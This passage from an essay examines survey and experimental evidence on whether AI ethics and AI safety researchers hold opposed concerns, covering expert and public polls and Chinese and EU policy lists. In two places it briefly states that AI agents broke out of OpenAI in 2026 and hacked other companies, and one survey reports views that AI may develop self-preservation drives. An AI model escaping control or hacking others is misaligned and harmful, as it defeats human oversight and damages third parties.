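In the published version of his chapter, Häggström (2026) argues that the perceived conflict rests "mostly on misunderstandings", chiefly the idea that the camps compete for a fixed pool of attention and money. He imagines two neighbouring fields, A and B. If the public has a fixed amount of interest in the two together, B loses whatever A gains. But if A's success makes people care more about the whole subject, some of the new interest will reach B. Researchers who wrongly assume the first case will resent each other for no good reason.

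That is a good point about money and attention, but it doesn't cover the whole dispute. In his own 2024 draft, Häggström names a second issue that may be more important, which is whether existential risk from AI is real. People can disagree about this even when they understand each other perfectly. Meredith Whittaker, the AI Now co-founder, has called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström thinks she is wrong but concedes that if she were right, there would be a strong case for spending the resources elsewhere.

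He finds that ethicists rarely explain why the arguments for existential risk fail, so he looks for psychological reasons why they reject them. One is that speakers who begin every talk with a joke about the *Terminator* may end up believing it. He labels these explanations as speculation, and some may be true, but they might not help relations between the camps, because people seldom feel understood when someone explains their opinions this way.

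### Quarrels without reporters

Much of the evidence suggests that the researchers get on no better when no reporter is present, which counts against the idea that the press created the division.

*Rolling Stone* printed in full a sentence in which Hinton ranks smarter-than-human AI above bias and discrimination as a threat but adds that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström writes that Gebru and Émile Torres cut the conciliatory second half when they quoted the sentence in an academic journal the next year.

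Gebru has also tweeted about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, an undated post on the effective altruists' forum, includes the tweet, but its writer still wanted the movement to give Gebru and Mitchell as much support as possible after Google's treatment of them. The other side has also been dismissive. Bristow and colleagues cite a 2023 post on the same forum by Steven Byrnes, who describes the complaint about distraction in his title as "a thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics".

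Bender objected to the news coverage itself, but for almost the opposite reason to Bristow's. In her view, it made the two groups look closer than they are. In a July 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, she rejected talk of a "schism" because the word implies that the groups were once a whole. She also disliked commentators presenting them as two sides of a debate at all. There is some evidence of a shared past, since both kinds of researcher attended the first AIES conference in 2018. But Bender's field did grow from different roots, and most members of the two camps were never part of a single group.

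Policy analysts, who, unlike newspapers, don't gain sales by covering a conflict, also noticed the quarrel. In CSET's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground or Be Swept Aside*, Helen Toner and Zachary Arnold want the two sides to stop, and complain that "doomers and ethicists focus fire on each other" while companies prepare to fight regulation of any kind.

Journalists made the quarrel famous, and they probably made it look more general than it was. The same few people appear repeatedly in the coverage: Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Whittaker on one side, and Hinton, Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Tegmark on the other. Reporters called them because they had strong views and were willing to state them in public. The coverage doesn't include people like the doctoral student who measures bias in language models and has never tweeted about longtermism, or the engineer whose job is testing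 whether models cheat.

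## Surveys of AI researchers and experts

Surveys can reach doctoral students and engineers whom reporters never interview. Researchers can also use them to ask the same person about both sets of harms, which the opposed-concern test requires. But most researchers who have surveyed the field have published only totals, which rarely show whether the same people hold both concerns.

Two of the largest surveys asked different questions about the risks of AI. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The following summer, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked respondents what worried them most about AI, and only 3.4% named existential risk. These results are compatible,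 because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about fake news or their own job.

### Naming one worry

O'Donovan's team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The 7.6% response rate includes everyone who began the questionnaire, but the final data cover 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

Of these, 3,718 wrote something in answer to the question about their one worry. The team read the answers and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories, including these:

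| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the last figure a corrective to the safety camp's focus on speculative risks. It is a fair correction to anyone who thinks AI researchers talk mostly about extinction, but by the same measure few of them put bias first, and bias led existential risk by only about 40 people. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

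Which camp looks bigger depends on which concerns one counts toward each. Bias, privacy and inequality total 12.3%, while existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears total 12.0%. Both totals may count some people twice.

The largest categories belong to neither camp in particular. Trust and safety staff deal with malicious use and misinformation every day. "Misuse" could mean a terrorist designing a virus or an employer spying on staff, and Karanam notes that few respondents gave a specific example.

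A survey question that allows only one answer can't show whether people who worry about one risk also worry about another. Suppose that of 1,000 researchers, 34 worry about extinction but not bias, 45 worry about bias but not extinction, and the rest worry about neither. The survey could produce the same results if all 1,000 were very worried about both, but most were slightly more worried about something else. A risk that few respondents name as their top concern may still worry most of them.

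Some respondents ignored the instruction and named several things, and the team allowed up to three categories per answer. The shares in the full table add up to about 137%, so between 18% and 37% of the answers fell into more than one category. Few people named either bias or existential risk, however, so these answers don't help much in judging whether the same people worry about both. If the two worries were unrelated and everyone had felt free to name as many as they liked, about six of the 3,718 people would have named both.

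O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 51% agreed. Those who agreed were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), and also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%), a typical concern of AI ethics. People who doubted that AGI was inevitable more often named hype (10% against 2%). Belief that AGI is inevitable therefore went with more worry of both kinds, which is indirect evidence against the picture of opposed camps. However, the people who named privacy may not have been the ones who named existential risk or alignment.

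Some answers fit the division between AI ethics and AI safety. One respondent wrote that they did not fear a rogue superintelligence, only how people use far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

### Choosing three

Letting people name three worries helps, but less than it seems to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries answered questions about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Each expert chose the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years.

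| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

No risk dominates, since even the most popular choice got only about twice the 12.5% expected if the experts had chosen at random. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, is a safety theme. Power centralisation worries AI Now as much as it worries people who fear a permanent dictatorship run with AI. Both camps have written about disinformation.

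Even a limit of three choices skews the result towards opposition. If choosing one risk had no bearing on choosing another, 12.5% of 12.5% of the experts, or about four people, would choose any given pair. But an expert who chooses bias has only two choices left for the other 23 risks. If the experts chose at random, only about three would pick a given pair, so two unrelated concerns would look slightly opposed. With only one choice, nobody can name both concerns, so they look completely opposed. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could count the pairs and correct for this.

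The experts also judged how severe each risk would be. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once for a world that carries on as now and once for a world in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Even with precautions, the average chance of catastrophe by 2030 stayed above 10% for five risks:

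- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- power centralisation (11%)

The figure for AI misalignment was 9%. Environmental harm and inequality ranked alongside dangerous capabilities, and all three ranked above misalignment, which looks like good evidence that experts no longer think in two camps.

The ratings are weak evidence that individual experts share both camps' concerns, because the experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. If specialists in labour markets rated inequality while alignment researchers rated dangerous capabilities, the combined list would include both camps' themes even if no one held both concerns. The threshold matters too, since $100 billion in losses is far less severe than extinction, and an expert on the environment could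 foresee such losses without giving any thought to extinction.

Only the question that asked people to choose three risks showed all 24 to every respondent. The risks also ranked differently on the two questions. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the top concerns and twentieth by severity.

Saeri and colleagues looked for people who already work on AI risk, and required two years in a relevant job or three contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The lists of contributors include Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued against the division in 2019. The experts' views may also have moved closer together between rounds as they saw each other's reasons. Delphi studies are partly meant to produce this effect, but it makes them a poor way to find out how far apart people were at the start.

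### Rating each danger separately

Grace and colleagues asked researchers to estimate the chance of extinction and to rate how much concern various scenarios deserved. The rating question is the most suitable kind for examining the division between ethics and safety, because respondents could express one concern without giving up another. More than half thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality.

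The totals alone don't determine how many researchers have both concerns. If 45% feared extinction and 55% feared inequality, for example, the share who feared both could be anywhere from zero to 45%. Some overlap is certain only when the two totals add up to more than 100%.

Having respondents rate each concern separately can also make the concerns look more compatible than they are. Some people rate everything high, out of politeness or because they are anxious by nature, and others rate everything low. Their answers would produce a positive correlation between fear of extinction and concern about bias even if the two were unrelated.

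Critics objected to how Grace and colleagues framed their questions, some of which asked respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that effective altruist funders had supported AI Impacts, the organisation that ran the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides how unsure they are.

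Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers think extinction is a real danger, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She mentioned that she had written a long piece on the counterarguments. She also said that the different concerns "all add together" as reasons to be careful, which contradicts the view that they compete.

The framing probably raised the estimates of extinction risk, but this matters less for testing whether the concerns are opposed than for the 5% median that newspapers reported. If leading questions raised everyone's estimate by five points, that median would be wrong, but the same people would still be the most worried about extinction, and any correlation with their other concerns wouldn't change.

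Refusals are a bigger problem. Dietterich declined to take part because of the way many of the questions were framed, and researchers who think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms may have done the same. If many of them did, the survey is missing the people who best fit the two-camp picture, and its results would overstate how comfortable the field is with holding both concerns.

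Margaret Mitchell, who also ignored her invitation, complained that the survey by Grace and colleagues left out authors from FAccT and AIES. This omission matters, but the survey probably still reached some ethics researchers, because it drew on leading AI venues and Silva and Oduro found that about two-thirds of AI ethics papers appeared at general technical conferences.

The survey is now more than three years old. AI Impacts (2024) lists rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon". Saeri and colleagues were still citing the 2023 round in June 2026. Its percentages can't be taken as what AI researchers think today, but its data could still show whether researchers who had one of the two concerns in 2023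 tended to have the other. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Tom Adamczewski has released code that lets anyone analyze the data themselves.

### Tools and agents

One survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), did find two clusters in the answers of 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

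| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

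Field's two clusters do not correspond to the ethics and safety camps, because none of the nine statements mentions bias, privacy, workers or any other harm that AI does now. If, as Roytburg and Miller put it, safety is about control and ethics is about justice, Field asked only about control, so respondents had no way to show how much they cared about justice.

The "tool" cluster doesn't resemble AI ethics either. Its members tend to want AGI soon. Emily Bender would agree with them that AI systems have no goals of their own, but she would hardly want companies to rush toward AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI, but they see this as a reason for audits and monitoring, not for moving faster. These critics would fall in the same cluster on Field's questions as industry engineers who think there is little to worry about.

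A few respondents made the missing point in their own words. When asked about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one said the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another said people mistakenly expect a catastrophe from rogue AI rather than from slowly accumulating damage to society, which is close to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk.

The clusters are also closer than their names suggest. While 77% thought researchers should consider catastrophic risks, 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

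Field's clusters group beliefs rather than respondents. Statements 4 to 6 of the survey would correlate with each other, and negatively with a statement about self-preservation, even if most respondents were near the middle of a single scale. Luye Bao and two colleagues did group people, in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. A program looked for people with similar answers and found five groups. The largest, with 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, and another 20.6% were simply positive. These groups differ in how much risk people see rather than which risks they care about, so they don't match the two camps any better.

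Field reports that 9.3% of respondents worked on safety. That fits 8 people out of 86 but no whole number out of all 111, so about 25 people probably didn't say what they did. The safety researchers' average scores are all whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most had been through the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study, so the averages in the table may describe the views of one class of students and their friends.

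Field also found that respondents who knew the safety camp's vocabulary worried more about catastrophe, and suggests that ignorance of the research explains some of the scepticism. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself. The link is weak (familiarity with such terms had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks), and it could run the other way, since people who find a danger frightening will read more about it. Field's experiment also counts a little against the explanation, because respondents hardly changed their minds after reading a five-minute passage, chosen at random from three warnings and an ordinary news story. However, people learn much less from such a passage than from studying the field.

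### Wording, samples and dates

| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | What they did | Can it show both concerns in one person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from leading AI venues | Estimated the chance of extinction and rated scenarios | Yes, for people who answered both questions |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Named one worry | No |
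| Field | Published in 2025 | 111 people, mostly academics | Rated nine statements about advanced AI | No, since none is about present harms |
| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | Chose three of 24 risks | Partly |
| Bo and colleagues | Published in 2026 | 93 people, mostly from one conference | Rated how useful research methods are for four risk scenarios | No, since it asked mainly about methods |

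O'Donovan's question is about what comes to mind, Grace's about what will happen, Saeri's about priorities for the next five years, and Field's about what researchers ought to think about. One person could give four answers that each support a different news story: naming bias as their main worry, putting the chance of extinction at 10%, leaving extinction off a five-year list because they expect it later, and agreeing that researchers should take it seriously.

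The surveys also sampled different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues reached the broadest group, and most of those people work in neither camp. Someone who uses AI to read medical scans, for example, may have no strong view about either extinction or bias. Their survey is useful for learning what AI researchers in general think, but the two-camp picture is about the much smaller group who study AI's harms. Bo's and Saeri's surveys reached that smaller group, but mostly those who join mixed projects.

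Response rates were low, at 7.6% for O'Donovan and colleagues, about 10% for Field, about 14% for Grace and colleagues, and 20% among the experts Saeri's team invited directly.

Researchers may have changed their minds since these surveys. All the respondents, except perhaps Bo's, answered before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of OpenAI and hacked other companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is a much stronger opinion than naming a top worry, but it doesn't place anyone in a camp, because MIRI and an abolitionist could give the same answer for quite different reasons.

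The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts in 2026, and their top concerns included disruption to jobs, the erosion of democracy, and AI companies gaining power over the governments that should oversee them. Concern about who controls AI appears in nearly all of these surveys, as power centralisation in Saeri's, authoritarian control in Grace's, and power concentration (3.9%) in O'Donovan's. Both camps have reasons to share this concern, so it is a poor way to tell them apart.

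### A survey that could settle it

A better survey would let people rate each harm separately, from biased hiring software to extinction, and would report how often the same person rated both highly. It would also include unrelated risks, such as a pandemic or a financial crash, to identify people who give high scores to everything. Researchers could then test whether people who fear extinction more than they fear other things also care more, or less, about bias.

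A random half of the sample should also get the question in O'Donovan's form, which has respondents name one worry. If the population looked divided only when respondents had to choose, the difference would measure how much of the apparent opposition comes from the questionnaire. A separate question would cover views on funding.

A survey to test the division would have to include FAccT and AIES authors, alignment researchers at companies and non-profits, general machine-learning researchers, and people in trust and safety and in security. Respondents would name the field they belong to, if any, and the survey team would check their answers against their papers. This would also test how reliably people can be assigned to a camp.

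The researchers would need about 780 people, a manageable number, for an 80% chance of detecting a weak correlation of 0.1 in either direction, and about 190 for a correlation of 0.2. With a sample of 93, the size of Bo's, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or stronger. A clearly negative correlation among people who work on AI's harms would be the best evidence yet for two opposed camps. A correlation near zero, or a positive one, would mean that people in one camp don't care less about the other's subject, though the camps may still have separate friends, conferences and funders.

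The main difficulty would be getting both sides to answer. Dietterich refused a survey whose framing he thought alarmist, and an alignment researcher might refuse one that treats concern about extinction as hype. For disagreements that their own method couldn't resolve, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. For this survey, a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher would write the questions together and agree beforehand on which results would count against each of their views.

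## Surveys and experiments with the public

Some AI ethics researchers say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. An experiment can test this by having some participants read about extinction and then comparing their worries about bias or lost jobs with those of participants who didn't. An ordinary poll can't test it, because it shows only what people think at one moment.

### Reading about extinction

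Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran this experiment three times in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

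One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic danger. A second group read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how strongly they expected existential risks, present harms and benefits from AI. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this might confuse a harm's probability with its seriousness, so the second experiment asked about likelihood and impact separately, and the third asked the original question and both new ones. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

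| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
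| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks the changes that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance alone.

The headlines made people slightly more afraid of extinction. Six of the seven ratings of present harms also rose, whereas they should have fallen if fear of extinction crowded out other fears.

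The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which the distraction argument predicts and which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger June experiment didn't repeat it. Judging by its p-value, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely under the same conditions. But the conditions differed slightly, because half of the May sample was British, and people in May rated one statement of each kind, whereas people in June rated all of them. The data are public, so someone could check whether the drop came from the British half. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, which would matter little even if it were real.

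Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to defend the safety camp. When she announced the result, she said that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, calls that wording "totally inappropriate" but accepts the finding, and points out that any bias she had was against the safety camp. In the University of Zurich press release, she says that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title.

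### Policymakers, funders and editors

The complaint about distraction is mostly about people who have to divide limited money or space. A foundation officer who reads about extinction may stay just as worried about biased hiring software and still move a grant from that problem to extinction risk, because the budget is fixed. An editor also has limited space on the front page. Participants in the experiments did not have to make such choices, because they could give every harm ten out of ten.

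*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, but these surveys don't show how a briefing on extinction would affect officials' priorities. A better test would be to have officials or grant-makers read such a briefing and then divide a fixed sum between projects.

The experiments also differ from real news in ways that could matter. Participants read five headlines once rather than following months of coverage. Those who read about existential threats read only about those threats, so presumably nobody saw the kind of story that made the two camps famous, in which one side tells readers to worry less about the other side's subject. A report that Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI is a bigger threat than bias might lower concern about bias even if a report about extinction doesn't.

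No other team seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest study is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people. Its lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the public to take AI risk more seriously. The researchers conclude that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in such a scenario. They also conclude that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If campaigners act on these findings, people who fear catastrophe will start talking about harms closer to home, though for tactical reasons.

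### High hopes and high fears

Hoes and Gilardi compared averages, whereas Luye Bao and her colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the American public into profiles representing different types of people.

Their method, latent profile analysis, sorts survey respondents into groups that aren't defined in advance. Suppose a survey has only two questions, whether AI's risks are likely and whether its benefits are. The program might start with a guess that there are two groups of equal size. In both, 80% of people call the risks likely, but 80% of the first group and only 20% of the second call the benefits likely. A member of the first group then has a 64% chance of saying "likely" to both (0.8 × 0.8), and a member of the second has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2). Someone who said "likely" to both therefore has an 80% chance of belonging to the first group (0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.16)).

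The program does this for every respondent, uses the results to recalculate each group's size and typical answers, and repeats the process until the results barely change. Then it tries three groups, four groups and so on. Adding groups nearly always improves the fit, so researchers use a score that penalises each extra group. After choosing the number of groups, they name each one based on its typical answers.

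O’Donovan and colleagues list the shares that Bao's team published in 2025.

| Profile | Perceived risks | Perceived benefits | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | high | high | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | low | high | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | high | low | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | medium | medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | low | low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Ambivalent scientists expect the harms that AI ethics studies and also expect AI to help the economy, health and security. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), the dissertation behind the later paper, based its groups on four risks: that AI will worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten personal liberties, and take people's jobs. None of these risks involves extinction or loss of control, so the questions didn't measure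 whether the ambivalent group shares the concerns of both camps.

The profiles do count against one part of the usual picture, that people who worry about present harms have a low opinion of the technology. Among the scientists in the dissertation, ratings of risk and benefit were almost unrelated. Risk ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in benefit ratings, a correlation of roughly −0.1.

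The exact shares are less certain. In the dissertation, 21% of scientists were sceptical, more than twice the later figure, and 29% of the public were ambivalent. Only the share of ambivalent scientists stayed the same, at 41%. The other changes may come from analysing the scientists and the public together, which Bao had suggested for future work. The dissertation takes its public figures from *Whose AI?*, by Bao, Krause and colleagues, which used an early 2020 survey of 2,700 American adults. The scientists answered in spring 2022, so the comparison is partly between two different years, and both surveys came before ChatGPT.

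### Experts and the public

In the dissertation, scientists and the public rated the risks of AI nearly the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, scientists rated the chance that AI will give some people too much power at 5.2, and the public rated it at 5.1. But scientists rated the chance that AI will strengthen the American economy at 5.2, while the public rated it at 3.7.

The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in its 2024 surveys of American adults and AI experts, which McClain, Kennedy and colleagues reported in 2025. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm, and a third were unsure. Most experts (73%) but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. Pew warns that its expert results represent only the experts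 who answered.

The clearest division in these surveys is between people who work on AI and people who don't. The two groups disagree mostly about AI's benefits and largely agree on its harms. In Pew's surveys, both doubted AI's role in news and elections. When O'Donovan and colleagues compared AI researchers with the British public, both groups ranked disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top harms.

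Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream Public Opinion Shifts* compares polls from August 2023 to January 2026 and finds that the share of Americans who call AI a risk rather than a benefit rose among men and women, with and without degrees. In Britain, the Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?* finds that 33% of the public think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks and 36% think the reverse.

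The most detailed recent poll, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 48.6% gave AI one of the top two ratings for risk to society, but only 24.1% did so for risk to themselves. In the same poll, 69.5% thought AI would have harmful unintended consequences and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones, so at least 21.2% thought both.

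These three polls mostly ask about AI as a whole, so they can't show whether people who fear extinction worry less about bias. Polls that ask only about extinction can't show this either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think present harms are more likely. Answering the question requires the correlation between the two concerns in the same people. Hoes and Gilardi found by factor analysis, which checks which answers rise and fall together, that existential and immediate risks form two distinct groups of worries. Distinct worries can still be correlated, as height and weight are, but the article doesn't report how closely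 these were. The correlation could be calculated from their published data.

### Do people know there are two camps?

None of these surveys asked whether people know about the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. It seems unlikely that most do, because the dispute is much more obscure than AI's tendency to make things up. In the poll by Eom and colleagues, only 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up, although 53.3% had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real.

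Most people may not share the safety camp's starting belief either. In the same poll, 41.5% agreed that generative AI "can only do what humans tell them to do", and a third disagreed. The poll was taken before AI agents broke out of OpenAI in 2026, so the answers may be different now.

People's views of AI don't follow party lines the way their views of other disputed subjects do. Nearly equal shares of Republicans (47.0%) and Democrats (48.7%) gave AI's risk to society one of the top two ratings. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that political ideology and media habits predicted Americans' views of climate scientists much better than their views of AI scientists. If many people were following one camp or the other in the news, their media habits would probably predict their views of AI scientists better.

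### Considered views or general unease

People who rate every AI danger highly may have weighed each one, or they may simply feel uneasy. The best evidence for unease comes from views on road safety, which has little to do with most AI risks. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 people from a Pew survey into four classes, with 29.1% in the most worried class, "Extreme Alarm". People more concerned about AI also saw worse problems on their local roads, such as speeding and drunk driving. Concern about AI doesn't cause dangerous driving, so at least part of the link probably comes from a general tendency to see danger. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which compares academic AI experts with the German public, treats a person's overall level of perceived risk as something like a personality trait.

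There are other signs that people use these scales loosely. In June 2024, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and benefits. Anyone who took a catastrophe for all of humanity literally would surely rate its impact higher. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 1,100 Germans on 71 possible developments. How much people valued each one depended almost entirely on its perceived risks and benefits, not on whether they expected it to happen.

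Opinions about extinction also change easily. Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk after about an hour, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, and the survey included no questions about present harms.

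But unease can't be the only explanation, because people distinguish between harms. Hoes and Gilardi's participants consistently thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and someone who was merely anxious would have less reason to think so.

The difference matters little for the opposed-concern test, since either kind of worry would make the two concerns rise together. It matters more for the claim that the public has listened to both camps and sided with both. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants how important they thought other social issues were, so their data could show whether the people most afraid of AI are just more worried in general.

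## Comparisons beyond the United States and Britain

Most of the researchers, reporters and survey respondents who gave the two camps their reputation live in the United States or Britain. Looking at countries with different universities, funders and politics would help show whether the division comes from the subject itself or mostly from the way the two fields happened to develop around San Francisco, New York, Oxford and London.

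### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It appears twice on the cover of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the Chinese state's main list of AI risks. The official English version translates it as "safety" in the title and as "security" in the name of the committee that wrote the framework, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260).

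Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), opens with the British institute that replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The change is hard to see in Chinese, because both names are usually translated the same way. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, wants engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word for guarding people and buildings, for security. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. A hacker could defeat that argument by planting a false software update. But if the review documents mention only an "*anquan* problem", the reviewers may recheck the list of hazards and never ask how the company protects its updates.

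The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Ethics has a separate word, *lunli*, which officials use often. The overlap between safety and security explains why Chinese writers seldom separate alignment researchers from people who defend models against attack, but it explains very little about how either group gets on with ethicists.

### Official lists that hold both sets of harms

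The boundary with ethics is blurred for a different reason. Officials put both sets of harms on the same list, as European officials do.

| Document | Discrimination | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's guidelines on AI ethics, 2021 | One of five kinds of ethical risk | Another of the five |
| TC260's framework 1.0, 2024 | Under ethical risks | Under ethical risks |
| TC260's framework 3.0, 2026 | A fault of algorithms | A fault of models, and a possible effect on society |
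| EU expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019 | One of seven requirements | A short passage on long-term concerns |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | A reason to regulate uses such as hiring, and a risk of the most capable models | A risk of the most capable models |

TC260's 2024 version puts discrimination and AI systems that seize power from humans in the same short list under ethics, which would puzzle most people in either camp.

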